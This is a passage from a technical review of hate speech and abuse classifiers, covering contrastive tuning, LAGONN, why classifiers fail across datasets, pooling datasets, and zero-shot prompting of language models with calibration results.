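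Contrastive tuning turns a few posts into many training pairs, but it also multiplies labelling errors. Eight posts labelled harmful and eight labelled harmless form 16 × 15 / 2, or 120, different pairs. If one of the 16 labels is wrong, all 15 pairs that include that post have the wrong target. Seven are marked as the same class when the classes differ, and eight are marked as different classes when the classes match. One wrong label in 16 (6.25%) therefore gives 12.5% of the pairs the wrong target.

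If a share *e* of the labels in a two-class dataset is wrong, about 2e(1 − e) of all pairs have the wrong target, because two wrong labels in the same pair cancel out. An error rate of 10% corrupts about 18% of pairs, and 20% corrupts about 32%. With more classes, the share of corrupted pairs is lower, because mistaking class A for class B doesn't change the target for a pair with a post from class C.

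The exact number of wrong pairs depends on how the software samples them. Tunstall and colleagues drew 20 same-class and 20 different-class pairs for each class, or 80 pairs for two classes. In the example, ten of these would be wrong on average, again 12.5%, but the number could easily be five or 15 by chance. The effect on accuracy isn't necessarily twice as large, because the second stage uses each label only once. Rechecking all 16 labels is worthwhile because it takes only a few minutes.

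### LAGONN

Bates and Gurevych (2023), in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, proposed LAGONN, which adds information about the most similar training post to the text before classifying it. It works like this:

1. An embedding model converts the training posts into vectors.
2. For each post, LAGONN finds the nearest other training post and appends that neighbour's label and its distance to the text.
3. The model embeds the extended texts, with or without SetFit's contrastive tuning, and logistic regression learns from the new vectors.
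4. A new post gets the same treatment, with its neighbour taken from the training set.

For example, LAGONN might add a separator and "harmful 0.7" to the end of "Nobody wants you here". Another version also appends the neighbour's text, but it was often unstable, so the main results use only the label and distance. A mislabelled training post is a particular problem for LAGONN, because LAGONN appends the wrong label to every new post that has the mislabelled one as its nearest neighbour.

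Bates and Gurevych compared LAGONN with other methods on five datasets as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 posts. For datasets with two classes, they drew 2%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the training posts from the harmful class. The table gives average precision on Toxic Conversations, a dataset of online comments, with 100, 500 and 1,000 training comments. SetFit and LAGONN retuned the embedding model each time, and RoBERTa is the base version with ordinary fine-tuning.

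| Harmful share in training | Frozen vectors | SetFit | LAGONN | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.1 / 24.6 / 30.1 | 8.8 / 18.1 / 24.7 | 8.9 / 17.4 / 26.4 | 7.9 / 21.2 / 33.8 |
| 10% | 23.3 / 33.0 / 37.1 | 21.8 / 44.5 / 51.4 | 22.7 / 49.1 / 53.4 | 24.1 / 43.1 / 52.1 |
| 25% | 29.0 / 36.1 / 39.1 | 33.6 / 47.2 / 46.6 | 36.6 / 48.2 / 49.9 | 34.2 / 45.5 / 52.4 |
| 50% | 29.5 / 35.9 / 40.2 | 35.7 / 32.6 / 37.4 | 40.4 / 40.2 / 39.8 | 32.3 / 42.7 / 54.1 |

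LAGONN usually outperformed SetFit, but often by less than the variation between runs. It did worse in some cases, such as on the most skewed samples of Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset.

With balanced data, repeated tuning harmed SetFit, which scored about the same with 1,000 comments as with 100. Tuning on the first 400 comments and then retraining only the logistic regression worked much better, raising the score at 500 comments from 32.6 to 52.7. This may be because tuning separates the training comments so well that logistic regression learns little from them, while comments not used for tuning better represent new ones. For balanced data, Bates and Gurevych recommend tuning on 50 to 100 examples per label, then freezing the embedding model.

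### Which classifier has won, and when

With very few harmful examples, frozen embeddings can be the best choice. When 2% of the training comments in Toxic Conversations were harmful, they performed best at every sample size until RoBERTa overtook them at 1,000 comments, 20 of them harmful. SetFit has few pairs of harmful posts to train on in such a sample, since two harmful posts in 100 form only one pair, which sampling then repeats.

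Whether frozen vectors beat SetFit and RoBERTa depends on the dataset. They did on a set of Quora questions, 2% of which were insincere, but the embedding model had been trained on similar questions. On the tweet dataset from Davidson and colleagues, with 500 training posts, 95% of them from one class, frozen vectors had a macro F1 of 34.7, compared with 44.0 for SetFit and 43.5 for RoBERTa.

Frozen vectors did particularly badly when the classes differed in grammar more than in topic. The task in one of the five datasets is to identify product reviews that describe something that didn't happen, as in "I wish I had loved this". With 100 balanced examples, frozen vectors scored 52.4 and SetFit scored 73.8.

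SetFit and LAGONN have done best with small, balanced datasets. Their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was large with eight examples per class and modest with 50. On Toxic Conversations with 50 harmful and 50 harmless comments, LAGONN scored 40.4, SetFit 35.7 and RoBERTa 32.3. With 1,000 balanced comments, RoBERTa scored 54.1, level with the LAGONN version that stopped tuning after 400. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, RoBERTa scored slightly higher than both SetFit and LAGONN with 1,000 balanced examples.

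With thousands of labelled posts, fine-tuning a large embedding model has usually worked better than training a classifier on its frozen vectors, especially when tested on datasets not used for training. But frozen vectors from a large model can match a smaller fine-tuned model. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, frozen NV-Embed scored 79.8 and the fine-tuned model with 560 million weights scored 79.6.

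Newer models could change these results for small datasets. Bates and Gurevych's embedding model had only 110 million weights, and Cheremetiev and colleagues did not test their larger models on a few hundred posts. Frozen vectors are at least a fast baseline. In Bates and Gurevych's speed test, training on 1,000 examples and classifying 51,000 took 23 seconds with frozen vectors, 207 with SetFit and 447 with RoBERTa.

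## Why classifiers fail on data from other sources

Classifiers usually score much lower on cross-dataset tests than on in-domain tests. The reasons for the drop are hard to establish because two datasets tend to differ in several ways at once.

### The record since 2018

Yin and Zubiaga review the early studies. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tested several models on Twitter hate speech datasets other than their training data, and two neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro F1. In 2020, Arango and colleagues found drops of about 30 points for two models that researchers had considered the best on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

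Arango and colleagues also found errors in the experiments that produced these two models' original scores. One team had extracted features from the training and test posts together, which leaked information about the test posts into training. The other had oversampled the data (duplicated posts from the rare class) before splitting it into training and test sets. If a post appears four times and a random tenth of the data becomes the test set, a copy in the test set has a 99.9% chance of having another copy in the training set. Part of the 30-point drop therefore came from inflated original scores.

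Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on four Twitter datasets and reduced all labels to two classes, abusive and not abusive. OLID is a set of 14,100 tweets labelled for offensive language. The table gives macro F1.

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
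| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Yin and Zubiaga summarise these results as drops of 2 to 30 points. The drops are 2 to 41 points if each score is compared with that of a model trained on data from the same dataset as the test set. This comparison is fairer because some test sets are easier than others. For example, the OLID model scored higher on Founta and colleagues' tweets (0.92) than on its own test set (0.77), mostly because those tweets are easy to classify.

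In the worst case, the model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets classified 56% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly, whereas flagging every tweet would have classified 77% correctly.

### Eight datasets for bullying and abuse

In *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, Larochelle and Khoury (2020) trained the same type of neural network on each of eight datasets and tested every classifier on all eight. Only the Formspring dataset has labels specifically for cyberbullying. The others cover hate speech, insults, toxicity or personal attacks, and Larochelle and Khoury merged all of these into one positive class. The averages in the table leave out each classifier's result on the dataset it was trained on.

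| Training dataset | Training messages | Recall, own test set | Average recall elsewhere | Average precision elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 1,443,899 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, toxic comments | 127,656 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 55,618 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 17,843 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 11,584 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
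| Formspring | 9,175 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Stormfront (white supremacist forum) | 7,879 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Insults in online comments | 3,947 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The two largest datasets produced the classifiers with the highest recall elsewhere. They are also the broadest, with six kinds of harmful content each, and Larochelle and Khoury credit both size and variety. Size alone explains little. Civil Comments has 11 times as many messages as the Wikipedia toxicity dataset but gave no better recall, and the smallest dataset did twice as well as Waseem and Hovy's. (The toxicity classifier also had some help, since part of its training data appears in the test set for personal attacks. Without that test, its average recall is 0.63.)

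The Wikipedia toxicity classifier found 84% of the bullying on Formspring, while the classifier trained on Formspring found 57%. However, only 21% of the messages the Wikipedia classifier flagged were bullying, compared with 53% for the Formspring classifier. It had learned to recognise rude language, which most bullying contains but is also common between friends.

### Topics and authors as shortcuts

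A classifier can do well on its own dataset by using a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the label there but not elsewhere. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) lists the words most strongly associated with abuse in two Twitter datasets. In Founta and colleagues' dataset, the top ten were nearly all swear words and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's, they included "commentator", "announcer", "football" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about women commenting on football.

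Wiegand and colleagues tested how this affects a classifier by training one on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and running it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

Wiegand and colleagues also removed 25 topic words from the dataset and repeated the training and testing, and macro F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead removed the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used to find the tweets, it fell to 76.3. Both tests used the original dataset, so they show how much of an in-domain score can depend on a few words. The real share is probably larger, because they only looked for topic words among the 100 words most associated with abuse.

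A classifier can also use authors' writing styles as a shortcut. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and one account wrote 1,915 of the racist ones, or 99%. Only 17 racist tweets were left when Swamy and colleagues downloaded the dataset, so their classifier had very few racist examples to learn from. This may be one reason it did so badly on other datasets.

Some of these shortcuts are easy to remove. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random posts that contain the suspicious words, since most random tweets about football, for example, are harmless. Both measures require someone to look for the shortcut first, and listing the words most associated with each class is a simple way to start.

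### The same label with different definitions

A classifier that has learned its original task well can still score poorly on another dataset if that dataset defines the positive class differently. Davidson and colleagues' dataset contains 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither. A classifier that flagged exactly the tweets that annotators labelled hateful or offensive would have a macro F1 of 1.00 if both labels counted as positive. If only hateful tweets counted as positive, the same classifier would produce 19,190 false positives and its macro F1 would be 0.22.

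Larochelle and Khoury concluded that classifiers trained on one hate speech dataset fail to recognise hate speech in another, partly because recall was only 0.17 when they trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and tested on Stormfront, and 0.15 in the other direction. But the two classifiers had learned different tasks, because the datasets define the positive class differently. In the Twitter dataset, 93% of the positive examples are offensive tweets that the annotators did not consider hate speech. In the Stormfront dataset, an offhand racial slur counts as negative unless the writer is deliberately attacking a group.

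The name of a class is a poor guide to how a dataset defines it. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2020 study in which Fortuna and colleagues averaged the word vectors of all posts in each class and compared the averages across datasets. "Hate speech" in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was very different from "racism" and "sexism" in Waseem and Hovy's, and closer to "identity hate" in a Wikipedia dataset. Averaged word vectors also reflect topics, so the distance between two classes is only indirect evidence about their definitions.

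A dataset's published definition does not reliably show what a model trained on it will detect. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) broke the definitions behind six datasets into components, such as which groups count as targets and whether stereotypes are included. They then fine-tuned two models on each dataset and tested them on an extended version of HateCheck. Most of the models missed things that their own dataset's definition explicitly covers.

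Some of these failures come from the training labels. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for example, counts hatred of men as hate speech, but annotators labelled as hateful only 120 of the 528 training posts that mention men. One post calling men trash has the label "hate", but two similar posts don't. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which is supposed to cover racism, 11 of the 64 tweets containing the word "black" are labelled racist.

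Khurana and colleagues also found that datasets with similar definitions did not transfer better to each other. This suggests that the wording of a definition matters less than how annotators applied it and which posts they saw. A team that wants to reuse a dataset would learn more from reading 100 of its labelled posts than from reading its definition.

The best training dataset in the study was a collection of posts written to fool classifiers, which was also the best English training dataset for Multilingual HateCheck. A model trained on it recognised 90% of the hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' dataset and 95% in HateXplain. These figures ignore false alarms, and 54% of the training posts were hateful, so the model may have achieved them by labelling too many posts as hateful. Khurana and colleagues then made the training set smaller in one experiment and less balanced in another.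 Only the loss of balance made performance on the other datasets much worse, which is encouraging for anyone who can label only a few posts but can choose which ones.

### Hate against different groups

A classifier may also fail because it has rarely seen hate against a particular group. To test this, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, built a separate collection for each target group from the same four datasets, since a dataset about racism and one about sexism will differ in much besides the target. Each collection contained equal amounts of hate from all four datasets, and 30% of its posts were hateful.

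Small versions of BERT, each trained on one collection and tested on the others, often had F1 scores for hate speech above 70 when the target group was the same and below 40 when it was different. Models transferred best within a category, for instance from one ethnic group to another, and particularly badly from race or religion to gender and sexuality. Whether the target was a marginalised or a dominant group made less difference.

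The design rules out base rates and the mix of sources as explanations, but the collections ranged from 1,816 training posts about Christians to 27,960 about women. Yoder and colleagues also duplicated some posts to fill the smaller collections. If they did this before splitting off the test posts, as the order of their description suggests, some same-group scores have the flaw that Arango and colleagues criticised.

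In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues studied ordinary posts across 12 languages and countries. They found a correlation of 0.76 between the best classifier's performance and how closely the targets of hate in existing datasets match those of real hate. The number of labelled posts available had no significant relationship with performance. With only 12 data points, however, one unusual country can strongly affect these results. India had the best performance and a good match, but it also had the highest base rate of hate, which by itself raises average precision.

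### Dialect and implicit abuse

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, ran them on millions of other tweets, and compared the results for tweets from people who mostly wrote in African American English with those for tweets from people who mostly wrote in Standard American English. The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson dataset labelled 17.3% of the first group offensive and 6.5% of the second. The one trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets labelled 17.8% of the first group abusive and 8.0% of the second. Nearly all the other comparisons also showed higher rates for the first group.

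Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the percentages are not error rates, and the two groups may differ in how often they swear. The study therefore also compared only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur, and the difference usually shrank but did not disappear. Wrong training labels are one likely cause. Swamy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 2,161 tweets in the 2017 dataset, about a tenth of its harmful examples, were labelled offensive or hateful although the people who wrote them had used a form of the n-word casually, as a sign of belonging to the group.

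Classifiers also have trouble with implicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues estimated how explicit six datasets were by measuring the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a list of abusive terms. In three datasets the share was between 65% and 77%, and classifiers trained on one of these had F1 scores of 70 to 86 on the other two. In the other three datasets the share was between 33% and 51%, and classifiers trained on one of them scored only 53 to 62 on the other two.

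However, the less explicit datasets also came from searches for particular topics, while the explicit ones were closer to random samples. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to isolate the effect of sampling by applying both methods to the same source. They drew 20,000 posts from a large collection of Wikipedia comments, either at random or by searching for topics like immigration and feminism, and did the same with Civil Comments.

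| Source | F1 for abuse, random draw | F1 for abuse, topic search |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic searches made abuse harder to detect in both sources, but changing the source made a bigger difference. Razo and Kübler attribute the gap between sources to the text itself. The two collections also used different labelling procedures, so some of the gap could come from the labels. All of these scores are in-domain, so they don't directly show how well the classifiers would transfer.

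The position paper *Implicitly abusive language* argues that existing datasets make implicit abuse hard to learn and that researchers should treat its subtypes as separate tasks. Larger models may also help. For example, embedding models gained up to 20 points on other datasets after training on implicit hate.

### From balanced datasets to ordinary posts

When a classifier moves from a training dataset to a platform, the base rate usually falls sharply. A classifier's probabilities reflect the base rate it learned from. If the harmful posts and the harmless posts each look the same in both places, a simple formula corrects for the change:

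new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose 30% of the training posts were harmful, but only 0.7% of the platform's posts are. If the classifier gives a post a 95% probability of being harmful, the odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) are 19. Multiplying these odds by (0.007 / 0.993) / (0.3 / 0.7) adjusts for the platform's lower rate of harmful posts. The result is odds of 0.31, or a probability of 24%, so the post is more likely to be harmless.

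This correction helps with choosing a threshold but doesn't change the order of the posts, so it can't improve average precision. Poorly chosen thresholds therefore don't explain the low scores on HateDay. The table compares existing academic datasets with HateDay for Perspective API and for the best open-source classifier in each language as of August 2024.

| Language | Open-source, academic data | Open-source, HateDay | Perspective, academic data | Perspective, HateDay |
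|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.2 | 9.0 | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| French | 35.7 | 16.0 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| German | 64.3 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 90.2 | 3.5 | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Spanish | 54.9 | 11.6 | 50.9 | 34.1 |

The Indonesian open-source classifier had the highest score in the table on academic data and the lowest on ordinary tweets. Perspective's score for French fell very little. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that Perspective generally did better because Google's developers optimised it for real comments and unseen data.

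Offensive tweets, which were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, were a major source of false alarms. They made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country ranked as most hateful. Other false alarms quoted hate speech, or were replies that might be hateful but made no sense without the conversation. Among the hateful tweets that the classifiers ranked low, political hate was overrepresented in 10 of the 12 samples, and so were tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

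The rankings are still far better than chance. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets that a classifier ranked highest, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hate in most languages and countries, whereas a random 1% would contain about 1% of it. Reviewing the top 10% would find 70% to 90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, reviewing the top 10% would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day.

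### Telling the causes apart

An ordinary cross-dataset test changes the definition, topics, authors, targets and base rate at once, which may be why researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such tests. Swamy and colleagues found that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts generalise better, but in Wiegand and colleagues' study, the two datasets that generalised best had the smallest shares. To measure the effect of one factor, researchers have to change it and keep the others as similar as possible.

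| Suspected cause | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Definition | The same test posts, relabelled under the training dataset's guidelines |
| Base rate | The same test posts, resampled to match the training base rate |
| Topic | The same dataset with and without the suspicious words |
| Author | Test posts by authors who do and don't appear in the training set |
| Target | The same sentences about different groups |
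| Dialect | Posts with the same meaning in two dialects, labelled by speakers of both |
| Sampling method | Two samples from one source, with the same annotators |

Wang and Song count 421 HateCheck templates that are identical for all seven target groups and have the same correct label. *When Does Hate Transfer?* trains a classifier on each language and tests it on all the others. Because its datasets are balanced and equal in size, differences in size or base rate can't explain any drop in performance between languages, but differences in definitions or topics still could.

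Correcting for one difference between datasets at a time gives an estimate of how much each contributes to a drop in score. Suppose a classifier scores 0.80 on its own dataset and 0.50 on another. Annotators relabel the second dataset's test posts under the first dataset's guidelines, and the score rises to 0.62. Different definitions account for about 12 of the 30 points. If resampling those posts to match the proportion of harmful posts in the training data raises the score to 0.68, base rates account for another 6. The remaining 12 come from unfamiliar topics, targets or wording, or from posts that are harder to classify. These figures are approximate because the causes interact, and correcting for them in a different order would change the results.

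Relabelling is the most valuable step, and a few hundred posts are enough for a rough answer. Neither Swamy and colleagues nor Larochelle and Khoury did it, so nobody knows how much of the drops they measured was due to the classifiers.

### Pooling datasets

Combining datasets may compensate for the narrowness of each one. Larochelle and Khoury merged their eight datasets and found that a single classifier trained on all of them did better overall than any combination of the separate classifiers. Merging can remove shortcuts. For example, if "football" appears mostly in abusive posts in one dataset and mostly in harmless posts in another, it no longer predicts much in the merged data.

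But the merged classifier had trained on part of every dataset in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would perform on new sources. On five of the eight datasets, its F1 was lower than that of the classifier trained on that dataset alone. F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.39 on Stormfront and from 0.55 to 0.46 on Formspring. Civil Comments supplied 86% of the merged messages, so the classifier probably learned that dataset's language and standards more than those of the smaller datasets.

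Conflicting definitions of harm make classifiers less reliable on data from other sources. Suppose a merged dataset contains 900 political insults from a team that labels them harmful and 100 from a team that labels them harmless. A classifier that can't tell the sources apart will learn to assign such posts a 90% probability of being harmful. It will be wrong about nearly every political insult by the second team's standard, and more data in the same proportions won't change that. The extra examples help with posts that both teams label alike. Whether merging improves accuracy depends on which kind of post is more common in the test data.

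Many projects still merge labels from different datasets. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines 16 datasets in four languages by merging "hate", "offensive" and "abusive" into one class. The paper includes a warning to keep this simplification in mind when comparing datasets.

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, kept the original labels instead. They turned 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples into questions, such as whether a text should be classified as hateful or which of several categories it belongs to. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, on all the questions and answers. Because the question names the category, the model can learn to give different answers for "offensive" and "hateful" on the same post.

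To test the model on unfamiliar data, they trained more versions, each without the training posts from one test dataset. The table compares these leave-one-out versions with the original model, models trained only on the test dataset's own training posts, and the full version. Most scores are macro F1. The averages in the second row cover the main yes-or-no question in each of five datasets, such as whether a post is hateful, misogynistic or offensive.

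| Task | No training | Other datasets only | Own dataset only | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Average of five yes-or-no tasks | 67.4 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| HateXplain | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| HASOC, targeted or not | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.3 | 52.8 |
| OffensEval, targeted or not | 72.8 | 66.2 | 62.3 | 66.2 |

Training on the other datasets raised the average score by 6 points, so the model learned something that carries over. Adding the test dataset's own training posts raised it by another 14. Some of that larger gain comes from tasks with categories that no other dataset contains, which the leave-one-out model could not learn. On the five yes-or-no tasks, the two gains were about the same size.

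Pooling datasets added little for a team that already has thousands of its own labelled posts. The full model scored 2.3 points higher on average than models trained only on the dataset being tested, and only 0.4 points higher on HateXplain. Edman and colleagues found the clearest benefits where two datasets used different names for overlapping categories, such as "derogation" and "discredit".

On 6 of the 17 tasks, leave-one-out training did worse than no training. Three of these tasks involve deciding whether a post is targeted. HatEval's guidelines count only posts aimed at an individual as targeted, whereas other datasets also include groups. The share of targeted posts also differs, from 51% in HatEval to 85% and 88% in the other two datasets. A model that has thoroughly learned one labelling convention will apply it confidently to data labelled under another.

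Putting each dataset's guidelines in the question might solve this. But Edman and colleagues point out that if every post from a dataset comes with the same guidelines, the model can use them as a label for the dataset without using their meaning. They suggest paraphrasing the guidelines many times so that the model has to rely on their meaning.

Synthetic posts are another way to get variety. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses posts that a language model generated in the voices of invented people. A BERT-style classifier trained on them had an F1 of 70.9 on HateXplain and 89.8 on HateBenchSet. The paper describes this performance as fairly stable, but the scores differ by 19 points. The two benchmarks have different labels, so the difference could reflect the definitions, the difficulty of the posts or the classifier. Finding out which would require a comparison that changes one of these at a time.

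## Zero-shot and few-shot prompting of large language models

A fine-tuned classifier reproduces the labelling habits of the team that built its training set, which is one reason it does worse on other teams' data. A prompted language model has no information about the dataset except what the user puts in the prompt. It can recognise a slur as an insult without examples because its training already covered the language and the common forms of abuse. But the prompt has to state rules that depend on the community, such as whether insults to politicians count as harmful.

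### From a prompt to a probability

*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt template, which gives the model a role, describes the task, adds a definition or instructions, presents any labelled examples and then the text, and specifies the answer format.

The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The user can let the model write an answer and search it for a label, or read the logits directly. If the logits for "Yes" and "No" are *a* and *b*, the probability of "Yes" among these two answers is:

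P(yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Logits of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88%. This number describes how the model is likely to continue the text, and it may differ from the share of such posts that people would call harmful. Labelled posts are needed to check whether the two match.

Written answers can also be unusable, because the model refuses to discuss hateful text or ignores the format. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B gave invalid answers to over 61% of few-shot queries about comments in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Dropping posts with unusable answers from a test would distort the score, since models probably refuse most often on the worst abuse. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) avoided unusable answers by appending the start of the expected answer to whatever the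 model had written and then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

### How many labels it takes to beat a zero-shot model

Iqbal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of zero-shot models with models trained on small samples. Their main zero-shot model was Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" released in September 2026. Such a model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. They also tested two open models of this type, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, and the Qwen3.5 models these were built from.

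For HateXplain, each model received the post, a question about how to classify it, and a one-sentence description of each class (hate speech, offensive and normal). Iqbal and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves, so the prompts did not include the definitions and examples that HateXplain's annotators used.

Jev had the highest zero-shot macro F1, at 0.514, followed by Qwen3.5-9B (0.487), Nimble-9B (0.470), Tev1-4B (0.458) and Qwen3.5-4B (0.441). DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on all 15,330 posts, scored 0.703. Logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs scored 0.645, although these counts contain little information about who is insulting whom.

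The next table gives the difference from Jev in points of macro F1 as the number of labelled training posts grows.

| Labelled posts | Word counts | DeBERTa | Adapter on Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.5 | +2.3 | +7.0 |
| 250 | −1.6 | +8.9 | not tested |
| 500 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +12.3 |
| 1,000 | +4.6 | +13.5 | not tested |
| 2,500 | +8.9 | +16.4 | +15.3 |
| 15,330 | +13.1 | +18.9 | not tested |

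Iqbal and colleagues consider a model to have overtaken Jev when the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is above zero. By this standard, the adapter needed at most 100 labels, DeBERTa needed between 100 and 250, and the word-count model needed between 500 and 1,000.

Iqbal and colleagues had used a large labelled development set to help choose the trained models' settings, which gave those models an advantage in this comparison. They therefore repeated the experiment with 20% of each small sample set aside for choosing settings, so that a model with a budget of 100 labels trained on 80. On HateXplain, all three methods overtook Jev at the same budgets as before. A team with 100 labelled posts and a 4-billion-parameter model could therefore do better than the best zero-shot model in the study.

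Hate speech was Jev's worst subject by far:

| Dataset | Classes | Jev | Word counts, all labels | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.514 | 0.645 | 0.703 | 100–250 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.870 | 250–500 |
| Question types | 6 | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 |
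| Virtual-assistant requests | 150 | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.980 | not reached |

The last column partly reflects the number of classes. DeBERTa needed almost the same number of labels per class on HateXplain (about 33 to 83) as on the home-assistant requests (39 to 78). On both assistant datasets, the models also chose from only about 20 options, which always included the right one. HateXplain is the only dataset on which word counts outperformed Jev, which is a better sign that something is different about it.

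### How much of the gap comes from HateXplain's labels

Jev matched HateXplain's label on 53.5% of the test posts. Some of the mismatches are probably not Jev's mistakes, given the problems that Eilertsen and colleagues found in the test labels. But even if Jev was right about all 335 posts whose labels they considered problematic, and all of them were scored as errors, correcting those labels would raise its accuracy only to about 71%.

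Ordinary disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the gap either, because Jev departs from the majority label much more often than a typical annotator does. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, usually two to one, so an annotator picked at random would match the majority label on about 84% of posts. That figure is slightly high because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

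Jev, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B all overestimate how common hate speech is. Averaged over the development set, they put between 44% and 58% of their probability on hate speech, which makes up 30.9% of the posts. They may be applying a broader definition than HateXplain's annotators did, for example by treating a slur as hateful where most annotators chose "offensive". The word-count result fits this explanation. HateXplain collected its posts by searching for particular terms, and a model that counts words can learn which of those terms annotators usually labelled hateful and which offensive.

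Girón and colleagues' results suggest that the way of asking matters as well. They reduced HateXplain to two classes and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random hateful post above a random post that isn't hateful (0.5 is guessing). These are the results for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from January 2025:

| Method | HateXplain labels used | AUC on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
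| One direct question | none | 0.625 |
| Ten questions, combined by a rule learned from other datasets | none | 0.802 |
| Fine-tuned on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus | none | 0.844 |
| Fine-tuned on HateXplain | training set | 0.924 |

About 22 points of the 30-point gap between the first and last rows closed without any labels from HateXplain. The model could evidently recognise much of what the annotators reacted to, but a single yes-or-no question was not enough to show this. The remaining 8 points are a rough estimate of what only HateXplain's labels could supply, including the dataset's errors and unwritten rules.

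These figures don't transfer directly to Jev's three-class score. The low result for the direct question may also be partly due to how the score was computed. The score was the probability of "Yes" after the model had written a justification, and by then that probability may have been close to 0 or 1 for nearly every post. Posts with the same answer would then be almost tied, which limits AUC.

### Probabilities that claim too much

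Platforms often act automatically on confident predictions and send the rest to a person, which works badly if the confident predictions are wrong. Jev gave 45.5% of the HateXplain test posts a top probability of at least 90%, but only 67.4% of those answers matched the label. For DeBERTa, the figures were 54.1% and 84.2%.

Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It is calculated by grouping posts into bins by confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by the number of posts in each bin. On HateXplain, the error was 0.279 for Jev and 0.141 for DeBERTa. Jev's error was only 0.007 on the virtual-assistant requests, so good calibration on one task does not guarantee good calibration on another.

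Iqbal and colleagues tried several corrections, including content-free calibration, which gives the model meaningless inputs such as "N/A", treats the resulting probabilities as its bias and divides later predictions by them. This lowered the macro F1 of all five zero-shot models on HateXplain by 8 to 15 points. The scores probably fell because a blank post really is normal, so a model that labels it "normal" isn't showing bias, and the correction makes it label too few posts normal.

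A second correction adjusts for changes in the share of each class. The usual formula requires the base rate of the training data, which a zero-shot model lacks, so the method uses the model's average predictions on unlabelled posts instead. If the average predicted probability of hate speech falls from 50% in one batch to 25% in the next, the method lowers the probability for each post, on the assumption that hate speech has become rarer, and repeats the estimate until it stops changing. In simulated shifts, this reduced Jev's calibration error only from 0.271 to 0.254. The method can't detect a constant tendency to overpredict hate speech, because that tendency affects both averages.

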